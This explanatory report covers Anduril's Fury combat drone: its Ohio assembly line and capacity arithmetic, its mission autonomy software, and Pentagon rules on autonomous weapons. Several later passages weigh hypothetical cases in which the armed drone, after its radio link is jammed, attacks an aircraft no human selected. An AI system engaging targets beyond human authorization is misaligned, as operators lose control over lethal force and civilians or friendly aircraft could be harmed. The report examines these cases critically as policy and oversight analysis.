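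Workers install the landing gear about halfway down the line, then the wings and engine. The last three stations are only for testing that all the systems work.

Published accounts disagree about which station handles the landing gear. Aviation Week, which toured the building in December 2025, put it at station 14, while Breaking Defense put it at station 12 after a tour in March 2026. Anduril designed the line so that work could be rearranged, and may have done so between the two visits.

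Until the Fury has landing gear, it travels on a custom-made wheeled cart. Other factories that build aircraft of this weight usually have overhead cranes, but Arsenal-1 has none. Anduril had built three versions of the cart by March, using technicians' comments, and each new version took about eight weeks. The stations are also movable and draw power and other utilities from lines above the floor.

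Anduril's chief operating officer, Matt Grimm, calls large fixed equipment "monuments" and wants as few of them as possible. He told Janes that the company could double a line, shrink it, move it or put another product beside it in the same space. Cushman reports in *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production* that in March the Fury line stood on one side of Building 1, which has about 866,000 square feet of production space. The building was mostly empty then, so its flexibility won't really be tested until three other products share it.

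At first, the launch crew of about 30 was to follow each aircraft through all 22 stations and learn the whole job. As production grows, Malone wants each technician to work at one or two stations, and eventually at just one. New employees would then have much less to learn and would get faster by repeating the same tasks.

### Why Anduril started without robots

Workers build the Fury by hand, a choice Malone explains by his experience at Tesla. He told Breaking Defense that Elon Musk's approach to the Model 3 had been "let's automate everything", which "really threatened the ramp", the climb from a factory's first products to its planned production rate. Malone said Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot.

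Automating early is risky because engineers have to settle every detail of a task before they have much experience with it. If the aircraft or the process then changes, they have to change the machine too. Malone told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a massive robot for installing the wings would have been very hard to change later. He would rather have people build the first aircraft and see which tasks are worth automating. He thinks the most likely candidates are painting, work on subassemblies and moving aircraft between stations.

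Flynn, who also worked at Tesla, told Aviation Week that training a person is generally easier than investing in the equipment and facilities for automation, and that he can always add automation once the volume justifies it.

The Tesla comparison is loose, but the differences mostly favor Anduril's choice. Tesla wanted to build thousands of Model 3s a week, so automation would have paid for itself quickly if it had worked. Anduril would build at most 150 Furies a year, or about three a week, so a wing-fitting robot would sit idle most of the time.

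Hand assembly has drawbacks that get worse as output rises. To triple its output, Anduril would need roughly three times as many technicians, including people willing to work nights. Hand drilling also varies from one worker to the next. If the holes in one Fury's wing don't quite match those in another's, a crew at a remote base can't simply replace a damaged wing with one from another aircraft. If Anduril adds robots later, it will have to install them on a working line while the Air Force waits for aircraft.

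Anduril plans highly automated, high-volume operations at its submarine-parts plant in Maryland, according to American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026). That is compatible with avoiding automation on the Fury line, because the Navy has been buying Virginia-class submarines for decades, while the Fury is a new aircraft that may still change.

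### From station time to aircraft per year

On a line like this one, the time spent at each station determines the output. Once there is an aircraft at every station, each move sends one finished Fury off the end and frees the first station for a new one. Two simple formulas follow:

aircraft per year = working days per year ÷ working days per station

working days to build one aircraft = 22 × working days per station

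Malone said that with a single shift, an aircraft would move every five days. In a year of 250 working days, the line would then finish 50 aircraft, which matches the company's initial annual goal of about 50. Each aircraft would take 110 working days, or 22 weeks.

With three shifts, the line runs around the clock and can finish five eight-hour days of work in one and two-thirds days. It would then produce 150 aircraft a year, the capacity Anduril advertises.

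| Shifts | Working days per station | Working days to build one aircraft | Aircraft per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 110 | 50 |
| Two | 2.5 | 55 | 100 |
| Three | 1.67 | 37 | 150 |
| Three, using the published "day and six hours" | 1.25 | 27.5 | 200 |

The last row comes from a figure that doesn't fit the others. Breaking Defense reported that Malone said three shifts would cut the time at each station to a day and six hours, or 30 hours. A line moving every 30 hours would build 200 aircraft a year. Inside Unmanned Systems used the same figure to calculate that each aircraft would take 27.5 workdays. Its multiplication is correct, but the reported time per station is probably wrong.

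Forty hours is a day and *sixteen* hours, so Malone may have misspoken or the reporter may have misheard. For the 30-hour figure to be right, the evening and night crews would have to work much faster than the day crew, which is hard to believe. *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Malone gave a different figure in July, when he said three shifts could build as many as 12 aircraft a month. That is 144 a year, which is close to 150 and far below 200.

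Discussing training, Malone said that a technician who specializes in one station has to know only two and a half days' worth of work. That is the station time when the line runs two shifts, so Anduril may expect to run two shifts for a while before adding a third. Malone didn't say so, however, and he may have been dividing the work some other way.

The capacity figure often appears without its conditions. In its June 2026 statement, which COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program* (2026) reproduced, Anduril said the line could deliver up to 150 aircraft a year "in its current configuration". IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* (2026) repeated the phrase in July, also without mentioning shifts. Anduril can build 150 a year only with three full crews, an aircraft at every station and no serious delays. The phrase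 is reasonable as a description of the equipment, since the 22 stations were in place, but a reader who takes it to include the current staff will badly overestimate the factory's output.

Anduril could also raise capacity by adding stations, Inside Unmanned Systems reported. If it split the same work among 44 stations, each would take half as long and the line would finish twice as many aircraft. Each Fury would still need 880 hours on the line, and Anduril would need more people to staff the extra stations.

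For now, the lower figure of 50 a year on one shift matters more. Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the Air Force wants more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. General Atomics will build some of them. If Anduril built a steady 50 a year from August 2026, it would have about 170 Furies by the end of 2029, so it could meet the Air Force's whole target with one shift.

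### The first Ohio aircraft

Anduril showed its first finished Ohio aircraft on 27 July 2026, 126 days after it announced the start of production. That period included 87 working days, excluding weekends and three federal holidays. The one-shift plan allows 110 working days, so the crew finished about four weeks sooner than the plan implies and averaged roughly four days per station.

That is surprising, because the first aircraft on a new line is usually the slowest to build. Workers are still learning, and the parts haven't all been together in that building before.

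Longer hours could explain the whole difference. Eighteen six-day weeks contain 108 working days, almost the planned 110. Ten-hour days would also explain it, since 87 of them total 870 hours and the plan calls for 880. Anduril hasn't said what hours the crew worked.

It probably also helped that the launch crew could concentrate on one Fury, whereas the planned pace is based on workers being spread along the line with an aircraft at every station. More employees joined over the following months, and Anduril had 133 at the factory by the day of the event, according to Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026), though some of them presumably had jobs other than assembly.

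The crew had a head start because it had trained in California. Anduril says it had already used its full-rate processes and tooling on the prototypes it built there, and in December 2025 it was testing the Ohio production system with a mockup. It may also have brought in sections partly assembled elsewhere before March, which would shorten the measured build time without making the line faster.

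It's also possible that the aircraft was not quite finished. A company can hold a rollout ceremony and complete some tests afterward, and Anduril had good reason to hold this one in July, the month it had publicly named for its first Ohio products. There is no direct evidence that Anduril left any tests until afterward, but the reports from the event by Axios, WYSU and Donaldson describe speeches, flags and families and don't mention an engine run or a flight.

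A single crew that spends 90 working days on each aircraft before starting the next will build fewer than three a year. To build 50 a year, Anduril needs enough people to staff all 22 stations at once and enough parts for 22 aircraft. The time between the second Fury and the third would therefore be a better measure of how fast the line can run than the time it took to build the first.

Malone still used the prototype's name, YFQ-44A, in his speech that day, and later aircraft may differ from this one. The Aviationist (2026) reported that it was not yet clear whether Anduril had changed internal components such as the networking equipment and flight controls. If Anduril changes these components for later aircraft, workers will have to relearn some of the steps they practiced on this one.

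### How a ramp fails

In its June statement, Anduril called scaling production and fielding the aircraft "the hard part". Aviation Week noted that of the three companies with candidates for the production order, Anduril, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman, only Anduril had never built a large jet in series. Flynn told Cushman that the company was making 15 times as many units in 2026 as in 2025, but that total covers all of Anduril's products, so a small drone adds as much to it as a Fury.

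Missing parts are the most common cause of trouble on a new line. With 5,000 entries on the parts list, a supply chain that delivers 99.9 percent of them on time still leaves each aircraft missing five on average. Managers then have two bad choices: hold the aircraft in place, which blocks everything behind it, or send it on and install the missing parts later.

The second choice produces what the industry calls out-of-sequence work, which usually takes longer than doing the job at the right station. Workers at the later station have their own work to do, and fitting a single late valve can add many more hours than it would have taken originally, because they may have to remove other equipment to reach the place and then test that equipment again.

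Malone told Breaking Defense that the line would have enough room in its early days for aircraft that are waiting for parts. He also expects to find out which suppliers are struggling while the pace is still slow. This is sensible, but at the advertised rate every station would hold an aircraft, so one that had to wait would either leave the line or stop it. A factory with this problem would have incomplete aircraft parked around the hall. From outside, the clearest sign would be several finished Furies arriving together after a long gap.

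A single difficult station can also slow the whole line. Suppose 21 stations keep to five days and the fuel system station takes eight. The line could then move only every eight days, and it would produce about 31 aircraft a year instead of 50. Hiring more people for the other 21 stations wouldn't help. The stations with hydraulics, fuel and avionics are the most likely bottlenecks, since Malone says most quality problems occur there.

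Defects do the most damage when they repeat. A "quality escape" is a defect that gets past inspection, so workers farther down the line or the customer find it later. If the production process caused the defect, rather than one person's mistake, every aircraft on the line may have it.

Anduril found a problem of this kind with an adhesive that workers had trouble applying correctly. The company decided to stop using it rather than train them to apply it better. "The best process is, no process," Malone told Breaking Defense. Removing a step that people keep getting wrong is a good fix, and it is easier for a company that can still change its own design. But engineers have to show that whatever replaces the adhesive is strong enough, and aircraft built before the change will differ from those built after. Malone described the change in March, before the Ohio line started, so defects had already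 turned up more than once by then.

People hired later will learn to work one or two stations from the original crew, and experienced technicians get less of their own work done while they teach. If hiring outpaces training, rework and overtime usually increase, and the factory can add many employees without finishing many more aircraft.

Both of the factory's buildings were also still unfinished when the first Fury came off the line in July. Flynn told Cushman that Anduril had moved the site's planned opening up from early 2027 to mid-2026. Malone told Axios in July that his team's timelines had never changed and that he felt no pressure to speed up. Both statements can be true if Flynn was describing the site and Malone only the Fury line.

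The second building hardly affects the Fury, because the first has plenty of room for it. The condition of the first building matters more, since construction there can interrupt work or force managers to move stations. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported in March that Anduril was building a hangar for ground tests. Jets need these checks after assembly before they can fly, so a late hangar could leave assembled aircraft waiting outside even if the line worked perfectly.

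### Aircraft and employees by December 2026

By early December 2026, the first Ohio aircraft was still the only one publicly reported as finished. Anduril had refused all year to give production numbers. In March it told Axios that it couldn't say how many Furies it would build in Ohio because the number might reveal classified details of the order. The day after the July event, Defense News (2026) reported that the company still hadn't announced how many the factory would produce.

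If every station had been full and the line had moved every five working days, a single shift could have finished at most about 18 more aircraft in the roughly 91 working days between 27 July and 4 December, for a total of 19. The real number is probably much lower, because a line that started with one crew following one aircraft takes months to fill. Anduril also publicized the first aircraft heavily and would have had good reason to announce the tenth.

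Employment is better documented, although the figures come from Anduril. The company hired its first 25 Ohio employees in July 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*. A year later, a spokesperson told Donaldson that the site had about 140 workers, slightly more than Axios reported. The company was advertising 95 jobs there at the time. The workforce had passed 300 by 19 October.

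That beat the March forecast of 250 but was less impressive compared with an earlier estimate. Aviation Week reported that Anduril had estimated 301 employees by the end of 2026 in its 2025 application for local tax incentives. The company had lowered its forecast and then reached the original number about ten weeks early.

More than half of the people employed in October had joined in the 12 weeks since the first aircraft came off the line. Kevin Kerr, Anduril's vice president of production, told J News Network that each new class of hires brought the skills and experience the factory needed to grow. New employees still need time to learn their stations, so hiring in September and October would have done little to increase the number of aircraft finished by December.

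The October figure was still the latest in mid-November, when Salley (2026), in *Anduril says Wall Street is next*, pointed out that the company reports its own job count. Anduril hopes to go public within two years, and Salley expects it would then have to disclose its production pace in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many of the 300 employees assemble Furies, or whether Anduril has started the second shift it would need to build more than 50 a year.

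## What the aircraft does without a pilot and who decides when it fires

A Fury can leave the Ohio production line mechanically complete but not ready to fight, because the Air Force buys its mission software under separate contracts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this approach "software sold separately." Whether the jet can fairly be called "autonomous" depends mostly on that software and on how much of an attack the Air Force is willing to leave to it.

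### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Flight autonomy is the software that makes the aircraft take off, follow a route and land. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a basic instruction from a pilot in a crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. In the magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

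Autopilots have handled much of the flying on airliners for decades, but nobody aboard a Fury can take over if the software fails. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff in April 2026 and resumed test flights about six weeks later with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

"AI-backed" mostly describes the mission autonomy software. One such program is Shield AI's Hivemind, which the company says lets an aircraft steer around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human intervention. FlightGlobal reported that on the Fury, Hivemind would handle tactical tasks, including targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons.

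These descriptions don't reveal how much of the software follows rules that engineers wrote and how much relies on models trained on data or simulated fights. Testers need to know this because they can inspect a written rule line by line, but they learn how a trained model behaves mostly by trying it in a great many situations.

"Semi-autonomous" has more than one meaning. Anduril applied it to the Fury's first flight in October 2025, in a company release that ASDNews carried as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026). Defense One wrote that the first semi-autonomous flight came in late February 2026, when the jet first flew with mission autonomy. Both were describing how the aircraft flew, whereas the Pentagon uses the word to classify weapons by who picks the target.

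### One patrol, from takeoff to landing

The Air Force hasn't published its tactics for the Fury, so the patrol below is hypothetical, but it follows the division of work that officials and companies have described. Suppose an F-35 pilot leads two Furies on a patrol to protect a tanker, an aircraft that refuels others in flight.

| Stage | What a human orders | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
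| Takeoff | A ground operator orders the launch | Flight autonomy takes off and follows a planned route to the F-35 |
| Patrol | The pilot assigns an area to watch | Mission autonomy chooses positions and headings, and flight autonomy flies them |
| Contact | The pilot judges whether the aircraft ahead are hostile | Mission autonomy tracks them and suggests what they are |
| Attack | The pilot selects the targets and authorizes the use of weapons | Mission autonomy moves the jet into position and may choose the moment to fire |
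| Return | The pilot sends the Furies home | Flight autonomy flies the route back and lands |

The pilot mostly tells the drones what to do, and the software works out how. A fighter pilot is already flying an aircraft and following a battle, so having to steer two more jets would be a burden.

A General Atomics test in February 2026 came fairly close to the patrol stage. Collins Aerospace's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. General Atomics said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy". The test is decent evidence that the software can follow orders for hours, but little evidence of how it would perform in combat, because nobody was trying to deceive it and the orders didn't come from a pilot who was busy flying.

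### The shared standard and the switch in mid-air

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard that separates mission autonomy from flight autonomy and defines how they connect. Roughly, the mission software sends a command to turn or climb, and the flight software, which is built around that aircraft's limits, carries it out. Because the connection is the same on every compliant aircraft, mission software written for one jet should also work on another.

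Engineers can then update the mission software often without risking the aircraft's basic safety. The Air Force can also change software suppliers without replacing the jets. A manufacturer that controls both the jet and its software can charge what it likes for every update, because the customer can't buy updates from anyone else.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the Air Force had paired Collins with General Atomics and Shield AI with Anduril for the first flight tests under the standard. Shield AI said on 13 February 2026 that it expected to begin flying on the Fury "in the coming months", and it did so eleven days later.

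On 24 February, a Fury prototype took off and flew itself to a designated point, where the operators activated Hivemind. Hivemind worked through a series of test cards, the written instructions for each task in a test flight. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own program, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which completed the same tasks before the jet landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) places the flight over the Mojave Desert.

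Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, revealed the flight at a conference in Colorado. He presented it as proof that the architecture allows quick changes. It is good evidence for that, because the aircraft switched between two companies' separately written programs without landing.

The flight is weaker evidence about the programs. The tasks were representative of combat, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), but the companies reported only that both programs completed them. A missile test didn't follow until July. Both programs also ran on the same airframe, so moving one to the General Atomics jet, which handles differently, would be a harder test of A-GRA. Shield AI has some experience with running Hivemind on different aircraft, having already used it on a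 General Atomics drone, a Navy target drone and a helicopter.

### The contest to supply the software

Anduril was not competing to supply mission autonomy for Increment 1 when it flew Lattice in February. Officials had disclosed in July 2024 that five companies were working on such software, but withheld their names for security reasons. In February 2026 the Air Force confirmed it had selected Collins and Shield AI. It chose Shield AI to mature the technology and reduce risk, which left the production contracts open.

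The Air Force announced those contracts on 17 June 2026, along with the aircraft contracts. It put Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI in a pool under a six-year agreement. It then funded three of them to get software ready for use: Collins, Shield AI and Anduril, which had been an outsider four months earlier. All three had already flown their software, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026).

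The first phase lasts six months. The Air Force will then keep "one or two" of the three for another six months, Helfrich told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By the end of the second phase, in summer 2027, a company's software has to be good enough for initial operating capability, the point at which the first unit can use the system. The Air Force will then choose one primary provider for Increment 1.

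The Air Force can buy software licenses from any of the six companies, including the losers, at any time during the agreement. This gives it an alternative if the winner falls behind or raises its price, though its value depends on whether the other companies keep paying to update their software without a large customer.

In an unusual arrangement, the Air Force will pay a vendor's full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback. This should help, because software can meet every written requirement and still be something pilots dislike. But pilots may prefer predictable software to software that wins more often, and they can't easily judge how it will behave in situations they haven't tried. In its announcement, the Air Force didn't say how much of the fee is at stake or how it will use operators' feedback to set the payment.

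If the six-month first phase began with the 17 June announcement, it ends in mid-December 2026. All three companies would then still be competing in early December, with the first cut about two weeks away. The cut could come later if the phase began after the announcement.

### Building the jets before choosing their software

Anduril is therefore building airframes months before anyone knows which mission software they will use. If a single shift on the Ohio line ran perfectly from late July 2026, it could finish about 45 more Furies by the end of June 2027, before the Air Force has to choose the software. The real number will probably be well below that.

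Anduril can build jets before their software is settled because A-GRA is designed to let the Air Force load or replace software on a finished aircraft. Waiting would also leave a trained workforce idle for a year. In the meantime, crews can train and test on the early jets with Hivemind or Lattice, since both run on the prototype.

A common connection doesn't guarantee that every program will run well on the same hardware. If the winning program needs a faster computer, more cooling or another antenna, technicians would have to open up aircraft that Anduril has already finished.

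If the February pairings still hold, choosing a single software provider will leave either the Fury or the General Atomics jet with software that its maker has tested much less. If Collins wins, the Fury would run software from the company that had been working with General Atomics. Anduril could also win both parts, in which case its software would fly General Atomics' aircraft as well as its own.

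The number of finished Furies may be higher than the number that can fight. A better sign of progress would be the number of production aircraft that run the chosen software and meet the Air Force's standard for initial operating capability.

### How the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can stop is still autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's input before attacking.

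A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A pilot who picks out four enemy fighters on a screen has selected a specific group, but ordering a jet to attack any J-20, a Chinese stealth fighter, does not meet the requirement because a type of aircraft is not a specific group.

Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. For a Fury to count as semi-autonomous, a human has to decide what it fires at but doesn't have to decide when. Keeping a human in control, in this sense, doesn't require someone to press a button at the moment of launch.

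Defense Department policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though Lawfare reports that many people believe it does, including some inside the department. Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous mainly determines how much review it needs. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in an urgent case. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if its designers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

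The Pentagon has to document why a weapon is exempt. For the Fury, that document would be much better evidence of who decides when the jet fires than the word "semi-autonomous" in a press release, which may describe only how it flies.

For every category of weapon, the directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will" in this passage, which could weaken the obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

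### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the best guide to how the Pentagon would classify the Fury. While the update was pending, Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse its categories.

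On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require ways for a human to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic used to select each target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

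The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it's hardly an attempt to stop them. It came from one committee and wouldn't bind anyone unless the full Congress passed it.

For the Fury, the records might matter most, because investigators could use them after a mistaken attack to check what the software had shown the pilot and whether the aircraft attacked the target the pilot had selected. Without them, investigators would depend on the pilot's memory and the vendor's explanation.

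Testing may be the harder problem. Helfrich wants a program that can respond to operators "every single day", and A-GRA makes that possible by keeping updates away from the software that flies the aircraft. But the mission software handles targets, so an update can change what the jet attacks without affecting its airworthiness. The directive requires changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing to be tested enough to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Frequent updates would mean more of this testing. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, which helps set the requirements, would lose two-thirds of its funding under the 2027 budget request, the Arms Control Association reported.

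### A clear case and a hard one

In the patrol example, four enemy fighters approach the tanker, and the F-35 pilot selects them and authorizes an attack. A Fury moves into position, picks which of the four to shoot first and launches a missile when it calculates that the range is right. The missile then steers itself toward its target. The whole attack is semi-autonomous because an operator selected that particular group of aircraft.

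If the pilot tells the Fury to shoot down any fighter that comes within 50 miles of the tanker in the next half hour, the attack is autonomous even if the pilot can cancel it, because nobody has selected the individual aircraft. It might still avoid the senior review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms locally against urgent or massed attacks, as long as the targets are materiel (military equipment).

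A tanker has a crew, and an incoming missile is plainly equipment. The directive doesn't settle whether a fighter with a pilot inside also counts as equipment, or whether a zone 100 miles across counts as "local", and both are more doubtful. Under a generous reading, the exemption could cover a good deal of air combat.

A lost radio link is harder to deal with. Enemy jamming could cut the connection after the pilot has selected the four fighters but before the Fury fires. If the jet keeps tracking the same four aircraft and attacks them, it is still attacking targets a human chose. But the human can no longer call it off, and the situation may have changed. The directive deals with part of this problem. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it has to end the attack or request new instructions. A Fury without a radio link can't request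 them, so it has to end the attack once it passes those limits.

A fifth fighter then appears and turns toward the tanker. If the Fury attacks it, the software has selected a target by itself. The older version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covered this case. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the system wouldn't select and attack anything an authorized human hadn't already chosen.

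The 2023 version dropped that sentence. The practical effect may be small, because a Fury designed to attack the fifth fighter would have an autonomous mode under the current definitions and would need the senior review unless an exemption applied. The exemption for defending crewed aircraft would be hard to use because it requires an operator who can step in. But the old wording described a specific behavior for engineers to build and testers to check, which they now have to work out from the definitions.

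The most troubling case involves targets the pilot has already selected. With the link down, the four fighters fly through a group of other aircraft, and the Fury loses track of them for a few seconds. Its software must then work out which four aircraft the pilot selected. A human has nominally chosen the targets, but the attack depends on the software's guess. A cautiously designed Fury would break off the attack whenever the match was uncertain, but an enemy who learned this could escape by flying close to other aircraft.

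The Senate draft wouldn't fully resolve these cases. A pilot can't use a method for ending an attack if the signal can't reach the jet, so the outcome would depend on the fail-safe that engineers had built in.

### Should a human always choose the target?

Under the Air Force's plan, a human pilot authorizes an attack before the Fury carries it out. The main reasons are legal and moral. Human Rights Watch regards human judgment as essential for complying with the laws of war, which require attackers to tell fighters from civilians and weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Accountability for mistakes is also a concern. In a story that Small Wars Journal republished, Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, said the US could be exposed legally and ethically if autonomous systems killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker.

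These concerns are weaker in a fight between military jets far out over the ocean than in an attack on a city, because there are fewer civilians to hit. They still apply, because airliners cross the western Pacific and friendly aircraft would be in the same sky.

The human's role can also become a formality. A pilot with several CCAs might receive a string of proposed targets in the middle of a fight, with a few seconds to look at each. If the software is usually right, the pilot will probably start approving whatever appears. The attack would still meet the definition of semi-autonomous, but the pilot would be adding little judgment.

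The military objection to requiring a human's approval before the aircraft fires is that approval depends on a radio link, which an enemy with good jammers can cut. If a Fury had to break off whenever it lost contact, China could disarm it without shooting it down. Waiting for approval also takes time, which could be fatal if the other side's aircraft don't wait.

Frank Kendall, who led the Air Force when it started the CCA program, has publicly moved toward this side of the argument, or at least toward treating it as unavoidable. He was careful while in office. In a July 2024 interview with Breaking Defense (2024), Kendall, a former human rights lawyer, called the combination of autonomy and lethal weapons something "we're very concerned about" and insisted that any weapon had to comply with the laws of armed conflict. Two years later he published *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare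 Whether We Like It Or Not*. In it, he warns that autonomous warfare threatens America's military dominance and that the country could fall behind without major changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*.

Kendall discussed the book's subject on 16 July 2026 at an event announced in the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026). According to MiGFlug's *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag* (2026), he argued that the critical question for CCAs was now pilots' trust, more than engine thrust or sensors. He suggested putting the jets into Red Flag, the Air Force's large air combat exercise, and seeing what happens.

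Pilots need this kind of trust in the Fury even under the current plan, because they won't fly next to an armed aircraft they don't trust. That doesn't mean the Fury should choose its own targets, since a pilot can trust it to hold formation, search an area and attack a selected aircraft and still want to choose the target.

Lethal autonomy could arrive as predicted and still work badly. If rivals field weapons that attack the wrong aircraft, copying them quickly would be a mistake. The important comparison is between a Fury that sometimes breaks off an attack it should have made and one that sometimes makes an attack it shouldn't have. How often each error would happen depends on software the Air Force hasn't chosen yet.

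Some defenders of autonomy begin with the danger to pilots. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an American F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026. The search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. This danger is a strong argument for taking people out of the aircraft, but it has no bearing on whether a person somewhere else should select the target.

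Red Flag could help answer that question if the Air Force used it for more than building confidence. Exercise staff could include friendly and civilian aircraft among the software's proposed targets, cut the radio link without warning, and record how often pilots approved a wrong target and how often the jet would have attacked one by itself. Pilot approval would be a poor safeguard if pilots caught few of the software's mistakes, but if they caught most of them, the Air Force would have a good reason to require approval even though it loses attacks when the link goes down.

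## Flight testing while production is under way

When Anduril began assembling Furies in Ohio on 23 March 2026, the aircraft had been flying for less than five months and had not yet fired a missile. Building aircraft before testing ends is called concurrency, and it carries the risk that workers will have to alter the early ones.

### What concurrency gains and costs

Starting production during flight testing saves time. It keeps the workforce busy, gives suppliers a reason to make parts, and speeds up the testing itself because several aircraft can fly at once.

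The cost depends on how many aircraft exist when a fault turns up:

cost of repairs = aircraft already built × cost of altering each one

The Ohio line is supposed to build about 50 Furies a year on one shift. If testers found a fault after six months at that pace, Anduril would have to alter 25 aircraft, or 75 if it were running three shifts. Assuming, purely for illustration, that each repair cost $1 million, the total would be $25 million or $75 million. This estimate leaves out the cost of stopping the line, changing the tooling and grounding jets that a unit was counting on, which can be worse than the cost of the repairs.

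Overlapping testing with production costs least while production is slow. Only one finished Ohio-built aircraft had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so a design fault found then would probably have been cheap to correct. The risk of expensive fixes rises if output grows faster than testers can complete their planned tests.

Technicians can fix a software fault across a whole fleet fairly quickly by loading new software, but they may have to take each aircraft apart to replace a weak part deep inside the airframe. Such a repair can be hard to justify on a cheap aircraft. A $2 million repair is about 2 percent of the price of a $90 million F-35 but nearly 7 percent of the price of a $30 million CCA, so the Air Force might prefer to keep a faulty early Fury for training rather than repair it.

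### How the F-35 showed the cost

The F-35 is the usual example of the risks of concurrency. The Pentagon started buying it in 2007, when a single test aircraft had been flying for a few months, expecting computer modeling to catch most faults in advance. In 2010, cracks appeared in a load-bearing bulkhead of a test airframe less than a tenth of the way through its durability test. Lockheed Martin had to redesign the part and strengthen aircraft it had already built.

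In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that reworking the first ten annual batches of F-35s would cost about $1.7 billion. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, called the F-35's early production "acquisition malpractice".

A more recent F-35 problem is closer to the Fury's situation. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a year because the software for an upgraded computer wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin kept building jets and parked them. When deliveries resumed, the aircraft had interim software that was good enough for training but not for combat. Anduril could end up with parked jets too, since the Air Force doesn't plan to choose the Fury's mission software until summer 2027.

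The Fury should be cheaper to fix than the F-35, which came in three versions, including one that lands vertically. The Fury is a small jet with no cockpit and a commercial engine, and the Air Force can accept losing one in a test. But without a pilot aboard, it is more vulnerable than the F-35 to flight software errors.

The Air Force intended this overlap. In February 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the program would move into "EMD light" and production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. During EMD, or engineering and manufacturing development, a program normally finishes and tests its design before building in quantity. The June contracts covered both EMD and production.

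Helfrich argues that it's better to take risks while buying an aircraft than while fighting with it. An 85 percent solution today, he said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*, is "infinitely better than a 100% solution that never arrives". But the usual alternative is a complete solution that arrives a year or two later, so the choice is harder than he suggests. The choice also depends on which 15 percent is missing. A Fury that can't drop bombs would still be useful against enemy fighters, but one that sometimes lost control after firing a missile would not.

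### Anduril's reply

Anduril responds to worries about early production by pointing to the experience it gained from using its full-rate tooling on the prototypes. Mark Shushnar, the company's vice president for autonomous airpower, said in June that Anduril had been refining its production system alongside the aircraft for two years and had fixed the problems it found, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

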